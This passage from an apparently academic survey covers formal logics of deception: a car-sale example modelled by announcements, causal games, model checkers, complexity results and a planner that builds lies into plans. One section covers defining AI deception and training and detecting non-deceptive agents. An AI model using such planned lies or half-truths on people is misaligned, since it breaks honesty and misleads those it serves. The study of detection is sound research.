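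Announcement logic compares the buyer's beliefs before and after the seller speaks, so it needs no causal connective. According to Fowler, Thieme and Licato (2017), in *Robotic Misdirection, For Good Causes*, Sakama used van Ditmarsch's agent announcements for a general theory of deception. It covers deception by lying, bluffing and telling the truth. In van Ditmarsch's notation, one can write "a deceives b about a fact ψ by lying that σ" as

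¬ψ ∧ ¬B_a ψ ∧ ¬B_b ψ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ [lie_a σ]B_b ψ.

The formula for bluffing has ¬B_a σ ∧ ¬B_a ¬σ in place of B_a ¬σ, and the formula for telling the truth has B_a σ there. The announcement operator changes to match. At w1 the seller deceives the buyer about s by lying that s, and she can also deceive him about s by truthfully saying that the engine is new. The silent seller does not deceive him, because nothing changes. Sartre's prisoner does not deceive the guards about the cemetery either, because ψ has to be false and here it is true.

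The version for telling the truth also applies to the frank seller, whose warning that the car is not sound makes the buyer falsely believe that the engine is old. Whether she deceives him depends on the definition of deception, and Fowler and colleagues quote two from Mahon. The traditional one requires the deceiver to cause the false belief intentionally, which one can express by adding I_a B_b ψ. The other requires only that x causes y to believe p, where p is false and x does not believe it. Fowler and colleagues prefer the second, under which the frank seller is a deceiver.

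The announcement formula covers only hearers who acquire the belief, because it includes the condition ¬B_b ψ. Announcements in this logic only delete arrows, so they cannot make a buyer stop believing a fact. Without the condition, every lie on any subject would therefore count as deceiving him about everything he was already wrong about. To describe a lie that saves a false belief, the logic would need hearers who can lose their beliefs, and some other message, such as a new report from the mechanic, that would have changed the buyer's mind.

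Sakama's theory deals mainly with credulous hearers. Fowler and colleagues doubt that deceiving such hearers is worth studying, since credulous hearers believe anything. They use sceptical hearers instead and also want the deceiver to have a goal. In their example, a robot guarding a laboratory has orders to avoid conflict. A would-be thief asks to be let in, and the robot falsely tells him that it no longer has the key. If he believes this and breaks down the door anyway, the robot has deceived him, but its strategy has failed.

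### Causes with dates

An announcement operator cannot express deception by omission, because the speaker announces nothing. Sakama's later epistemic causal logic adds this fourth type of deception by connecting what the speaker says or leaves unsaid to what the hearer believes at the next moment. *A Causal Theory of Speech Acts* likewise encodes causal relations between speech acts, beliefs and truth values, and translates them into logic programs.

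With B_b^t s for "b believes s at time t", and C_ab^t for what a communicates at t, the rules for the car sale could be:

- C_ab^0 s causes B_b^1 s. The buyer believes the seller if she says that the car is sound.
- ¬C_ab^0 ¬s causes B_b^1 s. He takes it to be sound if she doesn't say otherwise.

A definition of deception can now include a condition on what he believed at time 0. Adding ¬B_b^0 s limits it to beliefs he acquires, and adding B_b^0 s limits it to beliefs he keeps. But beliefs usually persist by themselves, and this needs a separate rule. If he already believed s, his belief at time 1 has two possible causes, and the dates do not show which mattered. Whoever writes the rules must also put in the link between her silence and his belief, because the logic does not derive it. Sakama and Caminada describe reasoning about deception as nonmonotonic, and this case shows why, since someone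 who learns about the mechanic may have to withdraw the conclusion that the seller deceived the buyer.

Dates also allow the formulas to describe self-deception. If a and b are the same agent, O'Neill's formula requires both B_a ¬σ and B_a σ, which violates consistency. The formula LIE_aa(σ) ⇒ B_a σ fails for the same reason. With dates, a seller can believe at time 0 that the car is bad, repeat her sales talk for a month, and then believe that the car is sound.

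In indirect deception, a false belief passes from one person to another. Suppose the buyer believes the seller's lie and repeats it to his wife. He causes her false belief but does not deceive her, because he believes what he says. The seller has not lied to the wife, so LIE ⇒ B does not apply to the seller and the wife. But E_a B_c s, where c is the wife, can still be true, because E_a doesn't require a to have spoken to c.

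### Deception as a reason for a decision

All these formulas take beliefs and intentions as given. In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) derive both from the agents' decisions. A structural causal game is a diagram of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what influences what and what each agent observes.

In their main example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows which, and either defends or retreats. A target sees this move and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) gives the signaller a payoff of 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks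 only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller then earns 2 by defending but would earn only 1 by retreating.

Ward and colleagues use three definitions:

- An agent believes φ if it acts as though it knew that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it known that φ is false.
- An agent intends to influence something if that was its reason for the decision, so that it would have decided differently if the effect had already come about.
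- S deceives T about φ if S intends to bring about T's decision, T believes φ, φ is false, and S does not believe φ.

The target would attack if it knew that the signaller was weak. It does not attack, so it believes that the signaller is strong. If the target never attacked, whatever the signaller did, a weak signaller would retreat and earn 3. The weak signaller therefore defends to prevent the attack, and it deceives the target.

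Ward and colleagues test the definition on two innocent cases. In the first, a submarine honestly reports a minefield's location to another submarine, but noise garbles the message and the receiver gets the location wrong. This is not deception, because the sender did not intend that result. In the second, a tennis umpire wrongly calls a ball in and the player believes the call. This is not deception either, because the umpire believes it too.

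The war game also shows how deception can preserve a belief the target already holds. The target initially assigns a probability of 0.9 to the signaller being strong, and seeing it defend doesn't change this, because both types defend. The signaller has only prevented the target from learning the truth. The definition covers this case, but not that of the mechanic's customer if he would buy the car whatever the seller said. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reports that the fuller version of this theory includes a theorem that an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome it cannot influence.

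But the agent only has to cause the decision, and the false belief can come from elsewhere. Suppose the customer believes his mechanic but hesitates over the price, and the seller lowers it so that he will buy. She intends his decision, and he has a false belief that matters to it and that she does not share. The definition therefore counts her discount as deception. Ward and colleagues explain their second condition as requiring that S cause T's false belief, but as written it requires only that T have one.

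Their test for belief also has a strange result. A signaller that always defends would do so whether it knew it was strong or knew it was weak, so by this test it believes neither, even though it has observed its type. Sahbane and colleagues say that the signaller does not believe it is weak. In terms of lies and bluffs, it is bluffing about something it has seen. A seller who calls every car sound would be bluffing too. If she sincerely thinks every car is sound but is wrong about one, she counts as a deceiver, because her words do not depend on the facts.

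Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to train agents not to deceive. One method removes the signaller's influence on the target during training. This works in the war game, but the signaller learns nothing in a second game, where it can earn a reward only by telling the target which of three numbers came up. The other method checks each new policy in every possible setting and rejects it if it is deceptive compared with a safe policy. This method produced the best honest policy in both games. Sahbane and colleagues concede that their games have a single time step and that checking every setting might become intractable in larger games.

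Later work disagrees about whether intention belongs in the definition. *AI Deception* (2025) leaves it out and counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. But its formal conditions require only that the belief differs from the signaller's own, so the belief can be true, as the guards' belief about the cemetery was. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that such behavioural definitions are useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a language model produced a falsehood. A model may repeat a common misconception because training made those words probable, or it may choose a false statement because it will mislead.

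Ward and colleagues' counterfactual test is meant to draw that distinction, though they admit that behaviour may not reveal an agent's beliefs and intentions. Applying the test to a language model requires changing what the model believes and watching what it does, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that it is difficult to tell whether an experimenter has changed the model's belief or only prompted it to play a role.

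## Checking the definitions on a finite model

A program can test a definition on a finite Kripke model by following the arrows between its worlds. The procedure is the same for lies, bullshit and half-truths.

### Labelling every state

The standard method, the labelling algorithm, works through a formula's subformulas from the innermost outwards and marks the states where each one is true. It marks atoms from the record of the facts, and formulas built with ¬ and ∧ from the marks already made at the same state. It marks a state with B_a φ if all of a's belief arrows from that state lead to states marked φ. The rules for I_a φ and C_ab φ are the same, but with intention and communication arrows.

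The program records whether B_b s holds at each state before it evaluates B_a B_b s, so at each state it only has to check the states that a's arrows lead to directly. Each subformula takes one pass through the states and at most one agent's arrows. The total time is therefore at most proportional to the length of the formula times the total number of states and arrows in the model.

All the definitions in BIC can be checked this way because they are static, meaning that they describe a single moment. Sakama and colleagues deliberately leave out how a message changes the hearer's beliefs, arguing that a speaker's sincerity depends only on what she believes and intends.

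The arrows must also obey the conditions that correspond to BIC's axioms. For the seller, these are:

- At least one arrow of each kind leaves every state.
- Her belief arrows meet the KD45 conditions.
- If a belief arrow runs from u to v, her intention arrows from u and v lead to the same states, and so do her communication arrows.
- If an intention arrow runs from u to v, her communication arrows from u and v lead to the same states.

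The labelling algorithm runs on any set of arrows, so a program has to test these conditions separately, which it can do by comparing lists of arrows. Suppose someone adds communication arrows to the original four-state car model but forgets the intention arrows. Every formula that starts with I_a is then true, because no arrow leads to a counterexample. The program would report that the seller intends the buyer to believe that the car is sound, and also that she intends him not to believe it.

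### The half-truth on six states

At w1 the seller says "the engine is new" (g) so that the buyer will conclude that the car is sound (s). The buyer doesn't believe s at any of the four original states, so those states are not enough to make HT_ab(g, s) true. The model therefore also includes v1 and v2, where he believes s.

| State | g | s | Seller's belief | Buyer's belief | Seller's intention | Seller's communication |
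|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (actual) | true | false | w1 | w2, w3, w4 | v1 | w1, w2 |
| w2 | true | true | w2 | w2, w3, w4 | w2 | w2 |
| w3 | false | true | w3 | w2, w3, w4 | w3 | w3 |
| w4 | false | false | w4 | w2, w3, w4 | w4 | w4 |
| v1 | true | false | v1 | v2 | v1 | w1, w2 |
| v2 | true | true | v2 | v2 | v2 | v2 |

The last four columns list the states that the arrows lead to. Most of the conditions hold trivially, because the seller's belief arrows are all loops. The only one that needs attention requires her communication arrows from w1 and v1 to lead to the same states, because her intention arrow goes from w1 to v1. If v1 had a communication loop instead, she would communicate ¬s there. At w1 she would then intend to tell the buyer that the car is not sound, but would not tell him. HT_ab(g, s) would still be true at w1, so evaluating the formula would not reveal the mistake.

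A complete BIC model also needs intention and communication arrows for the buyer. These arrows do not affect this formula, and copies of his belief arrows satisfy all the conditions.

The algorithm starts with the atoms and the sentences built from them, and then adds the buyer's beliefs:

| Subformula | Marked states |
|---|---|
| g | w1, w2, v1, v2 |
| s | w2, w3, v2 |
| ¬s | w1, w4, v1 |
| g → s | w2, w3, w4, v2 |
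| B_b g | v1, v2 |
| B_b s | v1, v2 |
| B_b(g → s) | all six |

With these marks in place, each of the eight parts of HT takes at most two more steps.

| Part of HT_ab(g, s) | Why it is true at w1 | Marked states |
|---|---|---|
| C_ab g | g is true at w1 and w2 | w1, w2, v1, v2 |
| B_a g | g is true at w1 | w1, w2, v1, v2 |
| I_a B_b g | B_b g is true at v1 | w1, v1, v2 |
| ¬B_a B_b s | B_b s is false at w1 | w1, w2, w3, w4 |
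| B_a B_b(g → s) | B_b(g → s) is true at w1 | all six |
| B_a ¬s | ¬s is true at w1 | w1, w4, v1 |
| ¬C_ab ¬s | ¬s is false at w2 | w1, w2, w3, v1, v2 |
| I_a B_b s | B_b s is true at v1 | w1, v1, v2 |

Only w1 appears in every row, so HT_ab(g, s) is true only there. The formula has 24 different subformulas, including the conjunctions that join the eight parts, so the program decides 144 times whether to mark a state.

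At v1, the situation the seller intends, seven of the eight parts are true, but ¬B_a B_b s is false because the buyer already believes that the car is sound and the seller knows this. The definition therefore no longer counts her as telling a half-truth once she has achieved her aim.

The seller's communication arrows from w1 and v1 could instead lead to v1 and v2, where the facts are the same as at w1 and w2. This would change what she communicates without changing the truth value of any part of HT at w1, so a modeller who checks only HT would miss it. As drawn, she also communicates "you don't believe the car is sound", because that is true at both w1 and w2. With the other arrows, she would communicate "you believe the car is sound". Drawing the arrows to all four states avoids both messages.

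### Rules that no speaker can break

Sakama and colleagues also offer rules for dishonest agents, and one of them is to lie as little as possible. If a salesperson can sell a product by falsely claiming that it is of high quality, she should not also claim that it is valuable. Let λ be the smaller lie, λ ∧ σ the larger one and φ her objective. The rule, for any σ that does not follow from λ, is

B_a(O-LIE_ab(λ, φ) → B_b φ) ∧ B_a(O-LIE_ab(λ ∧ σ, φ) → B_b φ) → ¬O-LIE_ab(λ ∧ σ, φ).

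In words, if she believes that either lie would convince the hearer of φ, she does not tell the larger one.

Checking this formula is not useful, because it is true at every state of every BIC model. Suppose the speaker tells the larger lie with objective φ. By introspection, she believes that she is telling it. If she also believes that telling it makes the hearer believe φ, as the second condition requires, then she believes that he believes φ. But by the definition of O-LIE, she does not believe this. The rule's conditions therefore exclude the larger lie, so no speaker can break the rule.

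The same argument applies to all nine formulas that Sakama and colleagues propose as rules, including those for preferring half-truths or withholding information to lying. The rules make sense in words, but the formulas fail because they use one state for both the time before the lie, when the hearer does not believe φ, and the time after it, when he does.

An announcement operator separates the moment before the lie from the moment after it. At w1, [lie_a s]B_b s and [lie_a (s ∧ ¬g)]B_b s are both true, so the seller can convince the buyer that the car is sound either by saying only that or by adding that the engine is old. The second lie also gives the buyer a false belief about the engine. A speaker can break a rule in this form, so checking it with a program can provide information about the speaker.

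### Updating first, evaluating second

To check [lie_a φ]ψ, a program first labels the original model with B_a φ and B_a ¬φ. These labels show which of the hearer's arrows to delete and where the announcement would be a lie. The program then deletes those arrows in a copy of the model, labels the copy with ψ, and combines the two sets of labels.

A formula can also combine static and dynamic conditions. At w1, HT_ab(g, s) ∧ [truth_a g]B_b s means that the seller tells a half-truth and that the buyer believes s after she truthfully says g. The first part is true by the tables above, and the second is true because her statement leaves the buyer only his arrow to w2.

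If the program uses intentions or communication after the update, it can keep the arrows for them unchanged. Deleting the buyer's belief arrows cannot break the conditions that link them to his other arrows, since fewer belief arrows mean fewer cases to check. But the deletion can leave him with no belief arrows, as happens to a credulous hearer who already believed the opposite.

When hearers are credulous or sceptical, a lie only deletes arrows, whether the liar is outside or inside the model, so the number of states stays the same. When hearers revise their beliefs, the update reorders the states but adds none. Each announcement operator in a formula therefore requires one more model, no larger than the first, and the total time still grows only with the length of the formula times the size of the model.

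We can use reduction axioms to rewrite a formula without its dynamic operators, which avoids building new models. But for the more general logic of action models, this rewriting takes exponential time in the length of the formula (Aucher and Schwarzentruber 2013, *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic*). For a program, updating the model is usually the better choice.

### Private lies multiply the states

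Suppose the seller tells the buyer that the car is sound while his wife waits outside and thinks that nobody is talking. Deleting his arrows at every state would change what she believes about his beliefs, although she has heard nothing. An action model avoids this by listing four possible events, each with a condition for when it can happen:

| Event | Condition |
|---|---|
| truthful statement | B_a s |
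| lie | B_a ¬s |
| bluff | ¬B_a s ∧ ¬B_a ¬s |
| nothing | none |

The seller knows which event is happening. When she speaks, the buyer thinks the event is the truthful statement, and his wife thinks nothing is happening. The update creates a new state for every pair of an old state and an event that can happen there. An agent has an arrow from one pair to another if she has an arrow between the two old states and one between the two events.

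Without the fourth event, this would be the ordinary lie inside the model. Exactly one of the first three conditions is true at each state, so the updated model would still have four states. Van Ditmarsch treats his logic of lying agents as a special case of action models.

The event "nothing" can happen at any state, so each old state now produces two new ones. The car model grows from four states to eight after one private message, sixteen after two and more than four million after twenty. A program can discard states that can't be reached from the actual one by following arrows, and merge states that satisfy the same formulas. The size of the reduction depends on the messages.

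The number of possible states can grow even when nobody lies. In an example from Aucher and Schwarzentruber, Wellington sends Blücher a message saying that he wants to attack at dawn. Blücher receives it, but Wellington believes that nothing has happened. Two possible states become three, because the model must now distinguish states where Blücher received the message from those where he did not.

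### How hard checking can become

Complexity theory measures how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input. A problem is in P if it can be solved in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. It is in PSPACE if the memory needed stays within such a limit, even if the time grows exponentially. It is in NEXPTIME if it can be solved in exponential time by a procedure that may make guesses and guesses correctly whenever a correct guess exists. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

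Aucher and Schwarzentruber give the following results, the last column of which they proved themselves.

| Question | Belief only | With public announcements | With action models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the formula true at this state of this model? | in P | in P | PSPACE-complete |
| Is there any model where it is true? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |

The second row matters for general laws, such as the theorem that every lie withholds something. A formula is valid if its negation is true in no model, so establishing a law automatically is usually much harder than checking one seller. The bottom right result also depends on the language allowing a formula to mention a choice between several events.

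For action models, Aucher and Schwarzentruber give an algorithm that avoids storing the millions of states. It keeps one original state and one event for each message, and goes through the alternatives one at a time, which saves memory but not time. To show that no essentially easier method exists, they translate another PSPACE-complete problem into this one. That problem is to decide whether a sentence of the form "for every value of p₁ there is a value of p₂ such that for every value of p₃ …" is true. Most computer scientists expect such problems to have no fast general solution, but nobody has proved this.

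De Haan and van de Pol (2018) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* that model checking is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, even with two agents and messages that change no facts. A case with only a seller and a buyer can therefore be this hard. The result holds even for S5 models, where nobody has a false belief, so the difficulty comes from who notices which event, not from the lying.

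Finding a deceptive statement is also harder than checking a given one. Arbitrary public announcement logic has an operator for what is true after every possible announcement, so it can express whether any announcement would convince the buyer. According to *On verifying expectations and observations of intelligent agents* (2022), checking formulas of this logic is PSPACE-complete, although each announcement is easy to check.

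### What a causal conditional adds

Sakama and colleagues' formula for deception by a half-truth, HT_ab(σ, δ) ⇒ B_b δ, contains the causal connective ⇒. To evaluate it, a program needs the model's arrows, and someone also has to supply a set of selected states for each state. In a six-state model, a cause could correspond to any of 64 sets of states, so if the selection may differ for every possible cause, there are up to 384 selections to supply, although six are enough for a single formula.

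The selection does not matter in the car model. A conditional φ ⇒ ψ can be true only where φ and ψ are both true, but HT_ab(g, s) is true only at w1, and B_b s is true only at v1 and v2. The formula is therefore false everywhere, so the seller never deceives the buyer by a half-truth.

This will happen with any seller whose belief arrows are all loops. HT requires that she does not believe that the buyer believes s, but if he did believe it, she would know. So under this formula a speaker can deceive someone by a half-truth only if she does not notice that she has succeeded. The combined formula HT_ab(g, s) ∧ [truth_a g]B_b s does not have this problem, because it requires the half-truth before the update and the false belief after it.

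### DEMO and SMCDEL

DEMO, the program that checked the game of Liar's Dice, is an explicit model checker. Jan van Eijck wrote it in Haskell. A user enters the states and arrows, applies action models to them, and asks whether a formula is true in the result. This is convenient for small examples because the user can print the new model and look at it. But the program has to store every state, and twenty independent atoms give more than a million states.

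SMCDEL, by Malvin Gattinger, is a symbolic model checker for the same family of logics. It describes sets of states by Boolean formulas instead of listing them. For agents with false beliefs, it can describe arrows in the same way, using a second copy of each atom for the state where an arrow ends. With g′ and s′ as these copies, the buyer's twelve arrows in the original car model become the single formula

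g′ → s′.

The buyer's formula, g′ → s′, means that he considers possible exactly those states where a new engine implies a sound car. The seller's four loops become (g ↔ g′) ∧ (s ↔ s′), which means that g and s have the same values at the start and end of each arrow. When she says that the car is sound, the update adds s′ to the buyer's formula. The result, (g′ → s′) ∧ s′, simplifies to s′, so he now considers possible exactly those states where the car is sound.

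SMCDEL stores such formulas as binary decision diagrams, which test one atom after another and keep only one copy of repeated parts. Jamroga and Penczek discuss these diagrams among the techniques that make verifying large systems feasible. The diagrams help when the arrows follow a simple pattern, as the buyer's do, but an irregular set of arrows may need a diagram about as large as the list it replaces.

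Neither program is designed for BIC. Since belief, intention and communication follow the same truth rule, one could enter "the seller's intentions" and "the seller's communication" as two extra agents with their own arrows. The update for an announcement would then have to leave those arrows unchanged. Otherwise, it would delete arrows for the seller's intentions as it does for a gullible listener.

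### Searching for a plan that contains a lie

A model checker evaluates a lie already written down, while a planner looks for a sequence of actions that makes a given formula true. In *Planning in Multi-Agent Domains with Untruthful Announcements*, Pham, Son and Pontelli (2023) present EFP3.0, which they believe is the first planner that handles nested beliefs and can include lies in its plans.

In the main example, a coin lies tails up in a locked box. Agent A has the key and wants to know which side is showing and to have B and C believe the opposite. B and C are looking elsewhere. A's plan is to signal to B, signal to C, open the box, look inside, and announce "heads". The lie has to come last because A cannot lie about the coin before believing something about it.

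The planner distinguishes lies from "misleading" announcements, in which the speaker doesn't know whether the statement is true. In van Ditmarsch's terms, these are bluffs, not true statements that mislead. EFP3.0 could in principle also use a truthful announcement to cause a false belief, but only if the hearer already has another false belief. The method that computes the planner's initial state comes from work on S5 theories, where nobody has false beliefs, so the buyer's prejudice about engines would first have to arise during the plan, for instance through an earlier lie.

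The hearers are sceptical. They accept a statement if they have no opinion on it and no reason to think the speaker untruthful, and otherwise keep their beliefs. Some agents may notice that an announcement is taking place without hearing what it says, and others may notice nothing. To cover all of them, the action model for a lie has six events:

| Event | Condition |
|---|---|
| the lie itself | the speaker believes ¬φ |
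| two events for those who hear the statement | φ in one, ¬φ in the other |
| two events for those who only notice that someone speaks | φ in one, ¬φ in the other |
| nothing, for those who notice nothing | none |

The arrows between events also have conditions. A hearer follows the arrow to "φ is true" only at states where that hearer doesn't already believe ¬φ, so one action model works for both trusting and suspicious audiences. However, the updated model is larger. If the seller says "the car is sound" in the original car model, w1 and w4 each produce four new states, and w2 and w3 each produce three, so the four states become fourteen before the program discards any.

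Pham and colleagues tested two versions on a 2.9 GHz quad-core computer with 16 GB of memory and a limit of one hour per problem. The first tries all shorter plans before any longer one, so the plan it finds is as short as possible. The second extends the partial plan that has achieved the most subgoals. The next table gives some results for problems whose goals require false beliefs.

| Problem | Shortest plan | First version | Second version |
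|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in the box, 3 agents | 4 steps | 0.56 s | 0.15 s |
| Coin in the box, 3 agents | 6 steps | 35.73 s | 1.34 s |
| Sharing secrets, 3 agents in 2 rooms | 2 steps | 4.15 s | 1.28 s |
| Sharing secrets, 3 agents in 2 rooms | 4 steps | 2,012.80 s | 3.41 s |
| Sharing secrets, 4 agents in 2 rooms | 2 steps | 177.57 s | 41.61 s |
| Talking along a corridor, 9 agents in 11 rooms | 10 steps | 902.84 s | 3.54 s, with a plan of 13 steps |
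| Talking along a corridor, 7 agents in 4 rooms | 8 steps | 46.60 s | no plan within an hour |
| Finding 2 boxes, 2 agents in 3 rooms | 7 steps | 1,349.77 s | no plan within an hour |

For the coin, each additional step multiplies the first version's time by about eight. For the secrets, the factor is about twenty, and with a fourth agent, finding even a two-step plan takes three minutes. The second version was usually less than 30 times faster, but on two of the 31 lying problems it was more than 250 times faster. It found no plan for nine of the 31. The first version solved them all, but only because Pham and colleagues stopped adding longer problems to a series once that version ran out of time.

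Two earlier planners, EFP1.0 and EFP2.0, solved none of these problems because their input language cannot express lies, so the result doesn't show that they are slower. On problems without lies, the fastest version of EFP2.0 was usually faster than the first version of EFP3.0, for example taking 24 seconds rather than 1,288 on a five-step problem about secrets. EFP1.0 returned wrong plans for some of the coin problems, which EFP3.0 solved correctly.

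Even without private messages, planning against an opponent is hard. The 2019 paper *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* considers a controller and an environment that take turns making public announcements. It proves that deciding whether the controller can force a given outcome is PSPACE-complete. The search terminates because every announcement that changes the model removes a state. With private messages, the search may never terminate, because they can add states without limit. Guillaume Aucher and Thomas Bolander showed in 2013 that no program can decide for every planning problem of this general kind whether a plan exists.

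Unlike BIC, a planner doesn't need intention arrows for A. The user still has to supply the goal, "B and C believe heads", and the program selects the lie as a means to it. The announcement then meets both of BIC's conditions for a lie, because A believes it is false and makes it in order to get B and C to believe it. But if the same announcement appeared in a plan for another purpose, such as distracting B, the planner would still label it a lie, because the planner's condition for lying depends only on what A believes.

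## Checking honesty over every run of a system

A model checker can determine whether the seller is lying at w1. A buyer might prefer to know that she never lies, whatever car she is selling. Checking this requires a model of everything she could do and formulas that cover all of it at once.

### Local states and runs

The usual models for this purpose are interpreted systems, which Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi popularised in their book *Reasoning about Knowledge* (1995). Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015), in *MCMAS*, use them as the basis for a model checker of the same name. Each agent in an interpreted system has

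- a finite set of local states, which contain what the agent has to go on at a given moment,
- a set of actions,
- a protocol, which lists the actions the agent may take in each local state,
- a transition rule, which gives the agent's next local state from the current one and everybody's actions.

Another agent, the environment, stands for everything else, such as an unreliable telephone line. A global state consists of one local state for each agent and one for the environment. All agents act at the same time, moving the system to its next global state. A run is an infinite sequence of global states that can arise in this way from an initial state, and a global state is reachable if some run contains it.

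The local states determine the arrows for knowledge, so nobody has to draw them. K_b φ is true at a global state if φ is true at every reachable global state where b has the same local state. Suppose the buyer's local state records only what the seller has told him. If her protocol lets her say "the car is sound" only about sound cars, then the car is sound at every reachable state where he has heard this, so he knows it is sound. If her protocol also lets her say it about bad cars, he doesn't know this, even on runs where she tells the truth.

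The temporal formulas for withholding used F and G to describe a single run. Putting A ("on every run from here") or E ("on some run from here") before F or G lets a formula cover all runs. AG φ means φ is always true on every run, and EF φ means φ is true at some point on some run. EF φ is equivalent to ¬AG ¬φ.

### Honesty and not lying

Let says_a p be an atom that is true when agent a has just said p. One can then write honesty about p as

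AG(says_a p → K_a p),

which means that a never says p without knowing it. A weaker requirement is that a never says p while knowing that p is false:

AG ¬(says_a p ∧ K_a ¬p).

Honesty implies not lying, since nobody can know both p and ¬p. The reverse does not hold, because someone who bluffs asserts p without knowing whether it is true, which is neither honest nor a lie. The next table shows whether each formula holds for five sellers of sound and unsound cars, with s in place of p.

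| Seller | Honest about s | Never lies about s |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects each car and says "sound" only about sound ones | yes | yes |
| Inspects each car and says "sound" about all of them | no | no |
| Inspects nothing and says "sound" about all of them | no | yes |
| Says "sound" when a gauge reads "good", though the gauge is sometimes wrong | no | yes |
| Never says anything | yes | yes |

The seller who inspects nothing is bluffing, because her local state is the same for sound and unsound cars and so she knows neither s nor ¬s. The seller with the gauge is classified the same way, although she may sincerely believe what she says. Caminada's definition in S5 has the same flaw, since it also replaced belief with knowledge. The flaw is more severe here because if the gauge is wrong on even one run, the seller lacks knowledge on all the runs where it is right.

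The silent seller is honest only because there is nothing to check. Evaluating EF says_a s as well reveals such cases.

Lomuscio and colleagues check a formula of almost the same shape for the muddy children puzzle:

AG((muddy_i ∧ saysknows_i) → K_i muddy_i).

The atom saysknows_i is true after child i says that he knows whether he is muddy. A muddy child who knows whether he is muddy knows that he is muddy, so the formula means that muddy children who make this claim are honest.

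Whether these formulas hold depends on how the modeller stores information. Knowledge in MCMAS depends only on an agent's current local state, so an agent can forget. Suppose a modeller uses one variable for both the result of the seller's inspection and her latest statement, so that her statement overwrites the result. After she says that a bad car is sound, her local state is the same as after she says that a good car is sound. She therefore no longer knows ¬s, and the formula for not lying is true even if she lies about every bad car.

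### Why knowledge cannot describe a deceived buyer

For the buyer's side, one might try to check whether the seller can ever deceive him with the formula

EF(¬s ∧ K_b s).

This formula is false in every interpreted system, because the buyer can only know what is true. A program that evaluates it will return "false" whether the seller is honest or a swindler, so the result doesn't show which one the seller is.

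The earlier models avoided this problem by giving the buyer belief arrows that do not lead back to the actual state. MCMAS has operators for what one agent knows and for what a group knows, but none for belief.

### Knowledge on the assumption that others follow their protocol

A repair comes from work on faulty systems. Lomuscio and Sergot, in *Extending interpreted systems with some deontic concepts*, add a notion of correct behaviour to interpreted systems. ("Deontic" refers to the logic of duty and permission.) In a deontic interpreted system, the modeller divides each agent's local states into green ones, where the agent has behaved correctly, and red ones, where it has not. Raimondi and Lomuscio (2005), in *Automatic verification of multi-agent systems by model checking*, use two operators based on this division:

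- O_a φ is true if φ is true at every reachable state where a's local state is green.
- K̂_b^a φ is true if φ is true at every reachable state where b has his current local state and a's local state is green.

The operator K̂_b^a expresses what b knows on the assumption that a is working correctly. If ok_a is an atom that is true exactly when a's local state is green, then

K̂_b^a φ ↔ K_b(ok_a → φ).

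So b knows only a conditional, which can be true while φ is false if a's local state is in fact red. K̂_b^a s can therefore represent the false belief of a buyer who trusts the seller. O_a φ does not imply φ either, so Governatori, Lomuscio and Sergot (2003) give O_a a logic of the KD45 type, like that of belief.

For the car sale, assume that the seller has inspected the car and speaks at most once. She can say "the car is sound" or "the engine is new". Her protocol is to say only what is true, but she may break it when she talks about whether the car is sound. The buyer's assumption that nobody puts a new engine into a bad car can serve as a protocol for a third agent, the garage m. Besides the four initial states, in which she has said nothing, there are six reachable states:

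| Facts as in | Car | Engine | Buyer has heard | Seller | Garage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w2 | sound | new | "The car is sound" | green | green |
| w3 | sound | old | "The car is sound" | green | green |
| w1 | not sound | new | "The car is sound" | red | red |
| w4 | not sound | old | "The car is sound" | red | green |
| w2 | sound | new | "The engine is new" | green | green |
| w1 | not sound | new | "The engine is new" | green | red |

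After the seller says "the car is sound", the buyer cannot tell the top four rows apart. K_b s is false in all four, but K̂_b^a s is true in all four, because the car is sound in both rows where the seller is green. In the rows with the facts of w1 and w4, the car is not sound, so ¬s ∧ K̂_b^a s is true there, which identifies the lie.

After "the engine is new", the buyer cannot tell the last two rows apart. The seller is green in both because she has told the truth, but the car is sound in only one. K̂_b^a s is false, so the formula does not detect the misleading statement. Trusting the seller is not enough to mislead the buyer here, because his mistaken belief is about garages.

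To catch the misleading statement, one has to add that mistake to the formula:

¬s ∧ K_b((ok_a ∧ ok_m) → s).

The car is sound in the only row that has "the engine is new" and both agents green, so the formula is true in the last row, where the car is not sound. But someone had to think of the buyer's prejudice, turn it into a protocol and mark the states that violate it. Like the announcement formula, this approach would count the frank seller's warning as misleading.

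The printed definition of K̂ for groups of agents is ambiguous. It can require φ to be true wherever at least one agent in the group is green, or only where all of them are. Raimondi and Lomuscio's explanation and algorithm both use the second reading, which the example requires.

The operator also fails if the buyer knows that the seller has broken her protocol. Suppose she could speak twice and said both "the car is sound" and "the car is not sound". No state where she is green would then fit what he has heard, so K̂_b^a φ would be true for every φ. Adding the condition ¬K_b ¬ok_a, "b does not know that a has broken her protocol", excludes this case. Even with this condition, K̂ describes what a trusting buyer would conclude, whether or not the actual buyer trusts her.

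The same idea helps the seller with the unreliable gauge. If the gauge is an agent c that is red whenever its reading is wrong, one can weaken honesty to

AG(says_a s → K_a(ok_c → s)).

She now passes, because the car is sound whenever the gauge reads "good" and is working. The seller who inspects nothing still fails.

### False acknowledgements and false reports about coins

In *The bit transmission problem revisited*, Lomuscio and Sergot argue that designers should also verify what happens when agents violate their protocols. In the bit transmission problem, a sender wants to tell a receiver the value of a bit over a channel that may lose messages but cannot change them. The sender repeats the bit until it receives an acknowledgement, and the receiver sends acknowledgements once it has the bit.

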